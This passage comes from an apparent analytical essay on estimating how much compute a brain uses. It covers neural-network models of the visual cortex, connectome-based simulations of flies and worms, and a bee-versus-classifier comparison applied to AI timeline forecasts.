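To see whether it continues, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks from scratch. They varied the networks' design and size, and the number of training images, from one per category to the full collection. They compared each network with recordings from about 200 neurons in V1 and V2 and 256 electrodes in V4 and IT, and tested whether the networks confused the same objects as primates do.

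They fitted a curve to each kind of score, where 1 is the highest possible and C is the training compute in units of 1e13 FLOPs:

match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

match to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

According to these formulas, increasing training compute from 1e19 to 1e21 FLOPs raises the behavioural score from about 0.39 to 0.54, but the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.45. The neural score never passes 0.48, however much compute is used. The behavioural score has no such ceiling, but reaching 0.9 would take roughly 1e32 FLOPs. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

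The C in these formulas is the compute used to train a network, while a brain-compute estimate concerns the compute needed to run one. The effect of network size is more relevant here, since a larger network usually takes more FLOPs per image. With the full set of training images, adding parameters raised the average score towards a limit of only 0.44. Gokce and Schrimpf calculated that extra compute is best used by increasing training data in proportion to C^0.7 and parameters in proportion to C^0.3. A hundredfold increase in training compute would then mean 25 times as much data but a network only four times as large. Past a moderate size, running a bigger classifier does little to improve the match with neurons.

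The ceiling of 0.48 depends partly on how well the regression connects units to neurons, which takes many recordings, so it is not the fraction of the cortex's computation that classifiers have reproduced. A larger study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), used eight datasets, including electrode recordings from monkeys and several kinds of human brain scan. In all eight, the match again levelled off as training compute grew. But it kept improving as the researchers used more recordings to fit the regression, and the number of recordings had the largest effect of anything they varied.

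On one set of monkey recordings with about 22,000 pictures, an ordinary linear regression scored 0.80, and a more flexible regression that shared information between animals scored 0.85. When extrapolated, the fitted curves for four of the datasets eventually reach a perfect score. This suggests that part of the apparent gap between classifiers and the cortex comes from having too few recordings, so that part isn't evidence that the cortex needs more compute.

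Gokce and colleagues also trained networks partly on the neural recordings. For a medium-sized network, this raised the average match only from 0.529 to 0.535, while its classification accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

The regression also takes compute, which is easy to leave out when counting a model's FLOPs. The linear versions averaged 230 million parameters, so applying one to a picture takes about 5e8 FLOPs, half as many as EfficientNet-B2 uses for its whole task.

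### Better classifiers as worse models

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 existing networks on recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two monkeys. Among the most accurate classifiers, those that did better on ImageNet were worse at predicting the neurons' responses. The same trade-off appeared in three older sets of IT recordings.

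The experiment mapped how strongly each neuron responded to different parts of a picture. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, but the experimenters shifted each picture to as many as 256 positions, so that a different part fell within the neurons' small window of view each time. Neurons responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to things that usually accompany faces. In highly accurate classifiers, the units that best matched the neurons often responded to the background instead.

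Linsley and colleagues then retrained six networks both to name the object and to rely on the parts of the picture that people had marked as important in an online game. The retrained networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than any of the 135 others. The extra goal changes what a network learns but not its design, so two copies of the same network can use the same number of FLOPs per image and still match the cortex to very different degrees.

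The later study by Gokce and colleagues does not show the same decline. Among the networks they trained on labelled pictures, more accurate ones matched the brain better on average, though the gains were smaller among the most accurate. The two teams used different networks and recordings. Linsley and colleagues used networks that other people had trained, which differed in many ways at once, and their own recordings covered 95 neurons in areas selected for their response to faces. The study by Gokce and colleagues was broader and better controlled, so it deserves more weight on whether the match declines. In both studies, though, extra compute and accuracy soon stopped improving the match by much.

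### Smaller models of cortical neurons

Researchers have also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a network that predicts neurons' responses well and removing as much of it as possible. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) recorded the responses of V4 neurons to about 78,000 pictures in three monkeys over 44 sessions. They then trained a model with 60 million parameters on these responses. After correcting for noise, it explained 60% of the variance in a typical neuron's responses, compared with 45% for the best ordinary classifier.

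They then built a separate small network for each neuron. Training these networks directly on the recordings failed because there were too few recordings, so they had the large model predict responses to 12 million pictures and trained each small network to copy those predictions. They then deleted filters (small patterns of weights applied across the picture) from each network until its accuracy began to fall. The resulting models had about 12,000 parameters each and still explained 55% of the variance.

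These small models also passed a more demanding test, in which Cowley and colleagues used them to design pictures that should strongly excite particular neurons, then showed the pictures to the monkeys. The neurons responded about 2.5 times as strongly as they did to ordinary pictures. The published version, *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026), reports that models of V1 and IT neurons can also be made much smaller.

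Du and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They recorded nearly 30,000 neurons in the V1 of six mice, each of which saw more than 30,000 pictures, and kept the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably. A two-layer network explained 71% of the explainable variance, almost as much as the 73% explained by a four-layer network. When they applied the same approach to Cadena and colleagues' monkey recordings, a two-layer network explained 56%, compared with 50% for the earlier five-layer model.

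| Model | Neurons | Variance explained | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (ResNet50) | Monkey V4 | 45% | about 6 million parameters |
| Large fitted model | Monkey V4 | 60% | 60 million parameters |
| Compact model, one per neuron | Monkey V4 | 55% | about 12,000 parameters |
| Earlier fitted model | Monkey V1 | 50% | 5 layers |
| Two-layer model, shared by all neurons | Monkey V1 | 56% | 16 and 320 filters |
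| Minimodel, one per neuron | Monkey V1 | 56% | 16 and about 7 filters |

Other studies support the same conclusion. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports that very deep classifiers predict activity in mouse visual cortex no better than classifiers with fewer than 12 processing steps. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* reports that compressed networks predicted brain scans better than the original network in parts of the human visual cortex.

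A model with few weights can still use many FLOPs, as the retina models do, so small models do not necessarily imply a low estimate for the brain. A typical compact model of a V4 neuron has 164 filters with at least 25 weights each, and it applies them at 784 or more positions in the image. That takes at least 6e6 FLOPs per image, so about 150 of these models would use as much compute as EfficientNet-B2. Running one for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons ten times a second would take more than 6e18 FLOP/s.

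But this would count the same work many times. Each compact model starts from the pixels, so it repeats the processing that the retina, V1 and V2 do before a signal reaches V4. Cowley and colleagues found that the models' early filters were similar from one neuron to the next, and that the models differed mostly in how they combined them. A joint model could compute the common filters once and use them for every neuron, as the retina models do with their first layers.

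The savings from sharing are limited. Du and colleagues could shrink the second layer to a few filters only when they modelled neurons one at a time. Modelling all the neurons together required hundreds of filters, because different neurons relied on different features. The compute that a whole area needs therefore depends on how many distinct features its neurons use in total, and recordings from a small sample of neurons are not enough to determine that number.

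### Good predictions by a different mechanism

Many features occur together in pictures, such as cows and grass, so a unit that responds to grass could predict a neuron that responds to cows, even though the two do different things. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers is a prominent critic of using prediction scores to compare networks with the visual system. In 2024, he and Gaurav Malhotra argued that classifiers' success at predicting the inferior temporal cortex (IT) comes disproportionately from how they process the background.

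Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, reply that this is a misunderstanding of what IT does. Its neurons also carry information unrelated to an object's category, such as details of the background, so a good model of IT should carry it too. Feather and colleagues also see no conflict between prediction scores and the controlled experiments that critics prefer, since researchers can use the results of either to measure similarity. They doubt that researchers have just learned to optimise the scores, because scores on many benchmarks have levelled off or fallen.

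The reply is right that background signals are not wrong in themselves. But it is harder to answer the response maps from Linsley and colleagues, which show network units and neurons responding to different parts of the same picture. IT may carry some information about backgrounds while the most accurate classifiers depend on it far more. Gokce and colleagues, who also rely on prediction scores, accept that a better score does not show that a network uses the same mechanism as the brain.

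The dispute doesn't matter for estimating how many FLOPs suffice to label pictures as well as people do, since the mechanism is irrelevant to that question. Carlsmith says that a model need not even make the same mistakes as people. But scaling the estimate up to the whole brain requires a task share, and if a classifier works differently from the cortex, there is little reason to think that it replaces any particular part of the cortex.

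### Comparing a model with a second brain

Researchers also disagree about prediction scores because they have no agreed passing mark. They usually compare a model's score with how consistently a neuron responds when the same animal sees the same picture again. Feather and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target, since even another animal's brain would fall short of it. They propose that a model should match a brain as closely as two brains match each other, and call this the NeuroAI Turing Test. A complete model would also have to match in behaviour.

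The test uses a measure of distance between two sets of responses to the same pictures. Researchers calculate this distance between every pair of animals, then between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the animal-to-animal and model-to-animal distances, and the model-to-animal distances are not systematically larger.

In a hypothetical case, a classifier predicts 60% of the repeatable responses in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), and a second monkey's neurons predict 65%. By the usual standard, the classifier misses 40% of those responses, but it predicts about 92% as much as the second monkey's neurons do.

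Feather and colleagues report that models' similarity to the brain has reached about 90% of the similarity between individuals for macaque IT, human brain scans and mouse visual cortex. They consider one widely used set of V4 and IT recordings close to exhausted as a test. Gokce and Schrimpf used recordings from the same source when they found that the match between models and neurons levels off below 0.5. Much of the shortfall may therefore be ordinary variation between monkeys, which no amount of compute would remove. The model that nearly passed the comparison between individuals was also small, based on ResNet-18, the smallest standard ResNet.

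The test can be too easy to pass when there are few animals. With two monkeys, as in several of these experiments, each set contains at most two distances. Even the most extreme result, in which both of the model's distances are larger than both of the monkeys', would occur by chance one time in six, so a test at the usual 5% level could never detect a difference. Only the second condition, which compares the sizes of the distances, could make a model fail. Feather and colleagues accept that limited data can let many models pass, but regard this as a fault of the datasets, and recommend measuring how the similarity between animals changes as researchers record more neurons and use more pictures.

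Models come close to passing only under narrow conditions. For macaque visual cortex, the result covers roughly the first 200 milliseconds after a picture appears. The best models fall far below the similarity between animals on recordings from the dorsomedial frontal cortex, taken while monkeys predicted how objects would move. Models of hearing and language also fall short. A small classifier may therefore be enough to reproduce the cortex's first response to a still picture, but that response is only part of what the visual cortex does, and how large a part is hard to say.

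## Simulated nervous systems of worms and flies

In a small enough animal, researchers can study the whole nervous system. They slice the tissue thinly, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace the neurons and synapses to produce a wiring map called a connectome. They can then simulate the network at any level of detail and compare the result with the living animal's neural activity and behaviour. If a simulation did everything the animal does, it would show that the FLOP/s it used were enough for that nervous system, and researchers wouldn't have to estimate what share of the nervous system performs a task and scale up from there.

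Most of the evidence comes from two animals: the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which has about 130,000 neurons in its brain, and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 in its whole body.

### A prediction for the fly

Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, estimated how much computing power a simulated fly brain would need before anyone had a complete connectome of one. His lower figure allows one FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse:

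135,000 neurons × 1,000 synapses × 10 spikes per second = 1.35e9 FLOP/s

He rounded this to 1e9. He thought it would be enough only for very simple models, such as integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. He considered these "almost certainly too far simplified" to be realistic, and preferred Hodgkin-Huxley neurons divided into compartments. One Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes about 1.2e6 FLOP/s, so he multiplied that by 1e9 to get 1.2e15 FLOP/s.

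This multiplication is a mistake because 1e9 is already the total number of synaptic events in the brain, while 1.2e6 is the FLOP/s needed to simulate a single neuron. Multiplying 1.2e6 by the number of neurons gives 135,000 × 1.2e6, or 1.6e11 FLOP/s. To reach 1.2e15, each neuron would need about 7,400 compartments, each requiring as much computation as a whole Hodgkin-Huxley neuron.

### A whole fly brain made of simple neurons

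Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used a connectome of the adult fly brain to simulate 127,400 neurons with about 50 million synapses. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) simulated only 20,089 neurons, and only with the brain at rest. The connections in that model had to be predicted from the neurons' shapes and positions.

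Shiu and colleagues used integrate-and-fire neurons, the type Collins had rejected. Each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and if the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires and resets. When a neuron fires, it excites or inhibits the receiving cell in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and the effect fades over several milliseconds. The team adjusted only one value, the strength per synapse. The rest came from the connectome, earlier measurements, and software that predicts which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. The team did not train the model on any task.

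#### What the model predicted

The team first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9 fire in every simulation. After the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, which shows that the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

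To test new predictions, the researchers used optogenetics, which genetically modifies chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. One prediction concerned Ir94e taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to an attraction to low salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to stop it responding to strong sugar. As predicted, activating Ir94e neurons in real flies suppressed the response to weak sugar but did not eliminate the response to strong sugar. Activating bitter-sensing neurons eliminated both responses.

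The model also worked for a separate circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons have similar numbers of synapses (103 and 78) onto a neuron in this circuit, but only the first group activated it strongly in the model. Recordings from flies confirmed this. Three inhibitory neurons may explain the difference, since silencing them in the model allowed the second group to activate the neuron too.

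In all, Shiu and colleagues checked 164 predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct. This percentage somewhat overstates the model's predictive ability because 106 of the predictions came from a single screen. In that screen, the researchers activated one cell type at a time and watched for proboscis movement, which only 14 types caused. The model predicted 101 of the 106 results correctly, but a rule that always predicted no movement would have predicted 92 correctly. On the other 58 predictions, the model's accuracy was 84%.

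#### What it missed

Many of the model's errors involved inhibition. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting them has no effect. In a living fly, a neuron called Phantom triggers feeding, possibly by inhibiting another neuron that inhibits the feeding circuit. The model could not reproduce this.

The model also failed on a neuron called Usnea, which seems to use neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on cells beyond the synapse. When the researchers disrupted a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides, but only in Usnea, the effect on feeding was the same as silencing the neuron. The model also leaves out direct electrical contacts between cells and the shapes of neurons, and the researchers do not expect its exact firing rates to be accurate.

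The model's predictions changed little when the team made synapses 30% stronger or weaker, with accuracy staying between 85% and 88%. The team had assumed that the neurotransmitter glutamate is inhibitory, and wrongly making it excitatory made the predictions worse than changing synapse strength did. Bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. Correcting this error only changes the sign of some connections, so it takes no extra FLOPs.

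### A visual system trained to see motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a model from a connectome and trained it. The model covers 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. Many of these neurons do not spike, so the model passes continuous signals between them.

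The connectome determined which neurons were connected and by how many synapses, and separate data on neurotransmitters and receptors showed whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. This left 734 unknown values, such as how quickly each cell type responds. The researchers set these by training the network to detect motion in clips from an animated film, without recordings of neurons. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies.

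Taken together, these ten models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. The best single model was right for 30 of them. The models also identified the T4 and T5 cells, which respond to movement in particular directions, as motion detectors. Networks with the correct wiring but random values for the unknowns could still predict preferences for light or dark, but they predicted sensitivity to direction poorly. Networks built using only which cell types were connected, and not which individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly even after training.

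Good performance on the task did not guarantee the right mechanism. In one group of the 50 trained networks, a type of T4 cell preferred upward motion, as it does in flies. In another group, the same cell type preferred downward motion because two of its input cell types had swapped their preferences for light and dark. The groups' average task errors were 5.297 and 5.316, a difference of less than 0.4%. Even the best models wrongly predicted that a flash of light would raise, rather than lower, the voltage of Tm4, a cell that feeds into the T5 motion detectors.

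### The FLOP/s of the fly models

The compute used by Shiu and colleagues' model depends on its time step. A step of 0.1 milliseconds is a common choice for spiking models and is fine enough for this one, whose shortest built-in delay is 1.8 milliseconds. Updating a neuron's two equations and checking its threshold takes about 6 FLOPs, so the total for neurons is

127,400 neurons × 10,000 steps per second × 6 FLOPs = 7.6e9 FLOP/s

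Synapses add little computation, because the model processes them only when a spike arrives. The strongest sugar stimulus made 455 neurons fire. Even if each had an average number of synapses, about 390, and fired 200 times a second, the synapses would add only 4e7 FLOP/s. The total is about 8e9 FLOP/s, or about 8e8 with a step of one millisecond.

Lappalainen and colleagues' model performs one multiplication and one addition per connection at every step. It used 20-millisecond steps in training and 5-millisecond steps in several later tests. Including the updates to neurons, the model takes between 1.6e8 and 6.5e8 FLOP/s. A separate network, which does not represent any part of the fly, converts the neurons' activity into a map of motion and takes roughly another 5e8 FLOP/s.

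| Estimate or model | Neurons | FLOP/s | FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins, spikes through synapses | 135,000 | 1e9 | 1e4 |
| Collins, Hodgkin-Huxley, as published | 135,000 | 1.2e15 | 9e9 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, corrected | 135,000 | 1.6e11 | 1.2e6 |
| Shiu and colleagues | 127,400 | 8e9 | 6e4 |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | 45,669 | 1.6e8–6.5e8 | 4e3–1.4e4 |

Shiu and colleagues' model uses about 8 times as much compute as Collins's lower figure and about 150,000 times less than his higher one. It is close to the lower figure partly by luck, because Collins counted only synapses, while nearly all the model's computation goes into updating neurons. He also assumed more synapses per neuron and a higher average firing rate than the model has.

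The model's success counts against Collins's view that integrate-and-fire neurons are too simple, at least for feeding and grooming reflexes. These reflexes involve only a small part of the brain. The 455 neurons that responded to the strongest sugar stimulus are 0.4% of the total, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the other neurons need to be modeled in more detail.

At 6e4 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating a human brain's 1e11 neurons would take 6e15 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's mechanistic range. But this extrapolation assumes that human neurons can be simulated in no more detail than the model's fly neurons, which have no separate dendrites and do not learn.

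Running time is a poor guide to how many FLOPs a model needs. Shiu and colleagues report that simulating one second of activity takes about five minutes on a single processor thread. If the model needs 8e9 FLOPs for that second of activity, the program performed fewer than 3e7 FLOPs per second of running time, while an ordinary processor core can perform billions. The simulation took that long because the software was slow, since the model needs little computation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one graphics processor can now simulate an entire nervous system the size of an insect's.

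### The worm with 302 neurons

Computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle to simulating a whole nervous system. If it were, *C. elegans* would have been the first animal with a complete simulation. Biologists published most of its connectome in 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten connectomes from individual worms. But Haspel, Baker and colleagues write in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023) that nobody has yet simulated the whole system.

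The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open project that combined models of the worm's muscles and swimming with the available wiring data. It also began cataloguing the ion channels in each neuron. Haspel and colleagues praise it as a major step, but conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along". A connectome does not give the strength or timing of each connection. Researchers also cannot recover those values by watching the worm move, because many different combinations can produce the same behaviour.

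#### Signals outside the wiring

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured how signals spread between the worm's neurons. The researchers used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms while recording calcium levels in the other neurons of the head, which rise when neurons are active. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

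The team compared these measurements with a simulation based on the connectome, which let signals travel along every possible route. Pairs of neurons with a strong predicted response tended to have stronger measured ones. But across all pairs, the simulation predicted the size of responses less accurately than using the average response for every pair. Fitting the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

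Some of the missing signals bypass synapses. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but many neurons responded when the researchers activated it. Three types of neuron responded strongly even though, based on the wiring, they should not have. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, these responses were weak or absent. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only through neuropeptides, some in less than a second. The mutants' signals also matched the wiring somewhat better than those of normal worms, as one would expect if neuropeptides caused part of the mismatch.

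The experiment is limited because the worms were immobilised and the genetic modifications had made them much less active than ordinary worms. Errors in the simulation's assumptions could also account for some of the disagreement. But some mismatches do not depend on the simulation, because many neurons with a direct synaptic connection showed no reliable response to each other.

The fly and worm results differ partly because the tests did. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether strongly activating one set of neurons would switch another neuron on, while Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response between thousands of pairs of neurons. The fly model might also do badly on the harder test. Shiu and colleagues cite the worm results as a reason to expect errors in circuits that rely on signals outside synapses. But Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptides may be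 unusually effective in the worm because they have only a short distance to diffuse.

#### Why more compute would not help

Running 302 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons takes 3.6e8 FLOP/s, and the V100 graphics processor performs 1e14. Neuropeptides would not make the simulation much more demanding. There are about 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons in the worm. Suppose each pair had its own direct link, and each link took 10 FLOPs to update 100 times a second:

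90,000 × 10 × 100 = 9e7 FLOP/s

This is less than a millionth of the V100's capacity. The difficulty is that nobody knows what values to give the 90,000 links. Simulating a body would add computation, but Collins expected an insect's body to need less than its nervous system.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent worm models reproduce parts of the nervous system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, covers a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. The researchers stimulated each simulated neuron in turn to produce a map of signals to compare with Randi and colleagues' measurements. Without stimulation, the network settled into a state that favoured forward movement, a bias earlier research had also found in the worm's network.

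*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) uses Intel's Loihi 2, a chip designed for spiking networks. Such chips could make simulations more efficient, but they do not provide the missing measurements.

In their 2025 review, Zanichelli and colleagues report that worm models with simulated bodies can reproduce specific behaviours. In larval zebrafish, a model based on a partial connectome accurately predicted activity in a circuit that controls eye movements. Other zebrafish models with simulated bodies reproduced how the fish swim to follow moving surroundings. A full zebrafish connectome was still in preparation, and the reviewers expected it soon. They scored simulations of several species on ten features, and no simulation did well on all ten.

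Models of the fly's brain and body have advanced separately. Lappalainen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that detailed models of the fly's body had made it possible to "contemplate" simulating brain and body together, but their own model has no body. Shiu and colleagues' model doesn't have one either, so they treated the firing of a motor neuron as a sign that a real fly would move.

Adding a body would make a simulation look much more like an animal, but lifelike movement alone is weak evidence that the simulated brain is right. Collins describes a 2012 worm model that moved like a worm even though its muscles were springs attached to a wire frame. A separate controller trained to move a simulated fly's legs may produce realistic walking whatever the simulated brain does. A better test would be to silence the same neuron in the simulation and in a real fly, then see whether their movements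 change in the same way.

### What would count as reverse engineering

Haspel and colleagues set a much higher standard than any of these models meets. They want to know how the output of every neuron and muscle cell depends on its inputs, including signals that travel outside synapses. To find this out, researchers would have to activate or silence neurons experimentally, because neurons can be active together without influencing each other. The resulting model, connected to a simulated body and environment, should:

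- predict the activity of every neuron, and how stimulating any of them affects the others and the worm's behaviour;
- perform all the basic behaviours, including crawling, turning, feeding, defecation, egg laying and, in males, mating;
- work under a range of conditions and experimental interventions;
- reproduce individual differences, so that a thousand simulated worms vary as much as a thousand real ones.

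The minimum requirements do not include learning, because it happens over longer periods than the proposed experiments could easily cover. A model could therefore meet them without reproducing the worm's ability to learn.

Haspel and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that such a model would require about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. They give this as 250 days, but it is 250 hours. Randi and colleagues recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, or at most about 75 hours in total. This is closer to the target than the mistaken figure suggests, but they activated only one neuron at a time, and measuring how inputs combine would require activating several together. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* adds that existing data on wiring, molecules and activity come from different worms, which makes them hard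 to combine.

Even in an animal as small as the worm, researchers have recorded at most about half of the neurons at once, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In larval zebrafish, recordings have covered about 80% of the brain, but usually too slowly to distinguish individual spikes.

These criteria are stricter than a brain-compute estimate requires, since a claim that a given amount of computing power is enough concerns only performance. Lappalainen and colleagues' networks with reversed motion detectors would be acceptable because they performed almost as well as those with the correct mechanism. But testing such a claim requires comparing how well the animal and the machine perform, which can't be done from a connectome or a map of neural signals.

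## Animals and cultured neurons set the same task as artificial networks

When an animal and a machine attempt the same task, researchers can compare how much computation each performs or how much experience each needs to do well. They have compared computation in honeybees and an image classifier, and have used newborn chicks and neurons grown in a dish to compare experience.

Eleni Shor published the honeybee comparison on the forum LessWrong in 2021, under the name guicost, after an internship at Open Philanthropy. She was checking a claim by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress from estimates of the brain's compute. Cotra had argued that computer vision models were about as capable as bees and used a similar amount of compute.

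Shor chose few-shot image classification, which means sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few labelled examples of each. She wanted to test the ability to learn new tasks, because a machine that was very good at this could teach itself to do many others. The task also had to suit bees. If they had evolved to do it, they might bring an unknown amount of inherited knowledge, and if it was too foreign to them, their brains might do it very inefficiently. She thought image classification avoided both extremes, but she chose it mainly because researchers had already tested it on bees and on machines.

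### Bees in a maze

The bees' results come from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee entered a maze through a chamber that displayed a sample picture, then flew towards a wall with four more pictures. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. Only the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water.

During training, the right answer was an exact copy of the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose it 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. In a harder test, none of the four pictures was identical to the sample, and the right answer was the one from the same category. The bees were again right about 60% of the time, although nobody had trained them to match categories. In separate trials, bees learned to tell apart pictures from the same category, so they were grouping pictures they could distinguish.

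Shor took the artificial network from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). The network converts each picture into a list of features, and a simple classifier uses those features to separate the categories. The test pictures are photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. Given one example of each of five categories, the network classified 72.8% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

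The bees chose among four options and the network among five. Shor estimated that the bees' 60% accuracy corresponds to about 55% with five options, so the network did better. She chose this network because it was the least accurate on the list she consulted, and therefore the closest match. But the bees' pictures were probably harder to classify, because two of the four categories were flowers that looked alike. She also calculated that the bees saw each picture from so far away that it covered only about 20 × 20 pixels of their vision.

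### A ratio of 1,000

To estimate the bee's compute, Shor used the mechanistic method. She took the numbers of neurons and synapses from a review of bee research and assumed that each one needs as much computation as Carlsmith allows in a human brain:

synapses: 1e9 × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOPs = 3e9 FLOP/s

firing decisions: 1e6 neurons × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e10 FLOP/s

The total for the whole bee brain is 1.3e10 FLOP/s. Bees learn mainly with their mushroom bodies, which contain about a third of the brain's neurons, so Shor assigned a third of this total to the task, or about 4e9 FLOP/s. Zhang and colleagues did not report how long a bee took to choose. Shor worked out from the number of visits in each ten-minute test that a choice took less than 30 seconds, and she "somewhat arbitrarily" assumed five. This gives 2e10 FLOPs per choice.

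She estimated the network's compute from that of a similar one, ResNet-18, which uses about 5e8 FLOPs on a 112 × 112 pixel picture. Adjusting for the network's smaller picture and its 12 layers instead of 18 gave 2e7 FLOPs. By this estimate, the bee uses 1,000 times as much compute as the network (2e10 / 2e7) and performs slightly worse.

Shor noted that counting the network's operations directly would be more accurate, but said she did not know how. The count is possible because Lee and colleagues published the network's dimensions. The network has four blocks, each with three layers of 3 × 3 pixel filters, and the picture's width halves after each block. The number of multiplications in a layer is the number of positions in the picture, times nine for the pixels each filter covers, times the number of input channels, times the number of filters.

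| Block | Picture size | Filters per layer | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.8e8 |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 160 | 1.4e8 |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 320 | 1.5e8 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 640 | 1.5e8 |

That makes about 5e8 multiplications and as many additions, or 1e9 FLOPs per picture, which is 50 times Shor's figure for ResNet-18. A factor of two arises because she appears to have counted each multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. The rest arises because ResNet-18 shrinks the picture before most of its layers, while this network starts at full size and has wider layers. *Constrained Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2022) reports 12.4 million parameters for a 12-layer network of the same width, more than ResNet-18 has.

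With the direct count, the compute ratio falls from 1,000 to about 20. The table also shows the results of the same calculation for the low and high ends of Carlsmith's ranges.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses, FLOP/s | 1e8 | 3e9 | 1e11 |
| Firing decisions, FLOP/s | 1e8 | 1e10 | 1e12 |
| One third of the total, FLOP/s | 7e7 | 4e9 | 4e11 |
| FLOPs in five seconds | 3e8 | 2e10 | 2e12 |
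| Compute ratio, network at 2e7 FLOPs | 20 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Compute ratio, network at 1e9 FLOPs | 0.3 | 20 | 1,800 |

Other reasonable choices would also change the ratio. A bee sees five pictures on each visit, the sample and the four options, while the network's figure covers only one. Counting all five would lower the central ratio to about 4. But a commenter on the post pointed out that engineers can cut the compute of such networks at least tenfold with little loss of accuracy, which would raise the ratio.

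### Which results would have counted against the estimate

Shor concluded that her result broadly supported forecasting from brain-compute estimates. The ratio of 1,000 was comparable to the uncertainty in the estimates, although it seemed large. She wrote that a much larger ratio would have made such forecasts more suspect, but she did not say in advance how large it would have to be.

The bee's figure could be anything from 3e8 to 2e12 FLOPs. If any ratio between 0.01 and 100 counts as rough agreement, part of that range would agree with any network that used between 3e6 and 2e14 FLOPs per picture. It would have been hard to find an image classifier outside those limits. EfficientNet-B2 and CoAtNet-7, the two classifiers from the estimates based on the visual cortex, would both have passed, although they use very different amounts of compute.

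Results outside those limits would have been more informative, although a wrong estimate of the share of the brain used for the task, or a difference in efficiency, could still have contributed to them. If a network had matched the bees with 1e5 FLOPs, even the lowest figure for the bee would have given a ratio of about 3,000. Even the highest figure would have given a ratio of 0.0002 if every capable network had needed 1e16 FLOPs, and assigning the whole brain to the task would only have tripled that ratio.

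The share of the mushroom bodies used for the task could alone account for a ratio of 20. Shor found that the bee would still be less efficient than the network if Carlsmith's guesses for the visual cortex, 0.3% to 10%, applied to the mushroom bodies. The same percentages applied to the direct count would give a ratio between 0.06 and 2, so it would be unclear whether the bee or the network uses less computation.

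### From bees to a forecast

Shor also applied her ratio to Cotra's forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. If image classifiers need a thousandth of a bee's compute, a transformative system might need a thousandth of a human brain's, or 1e10 to 1e14 FLOP/s. Cotra's central figure was 1e16. Using the lower range in Cotra's model moved the median forecast from around 2050 to around 2035. Shor called this calculation very naive and suggested moving the forecast only to about 2045.

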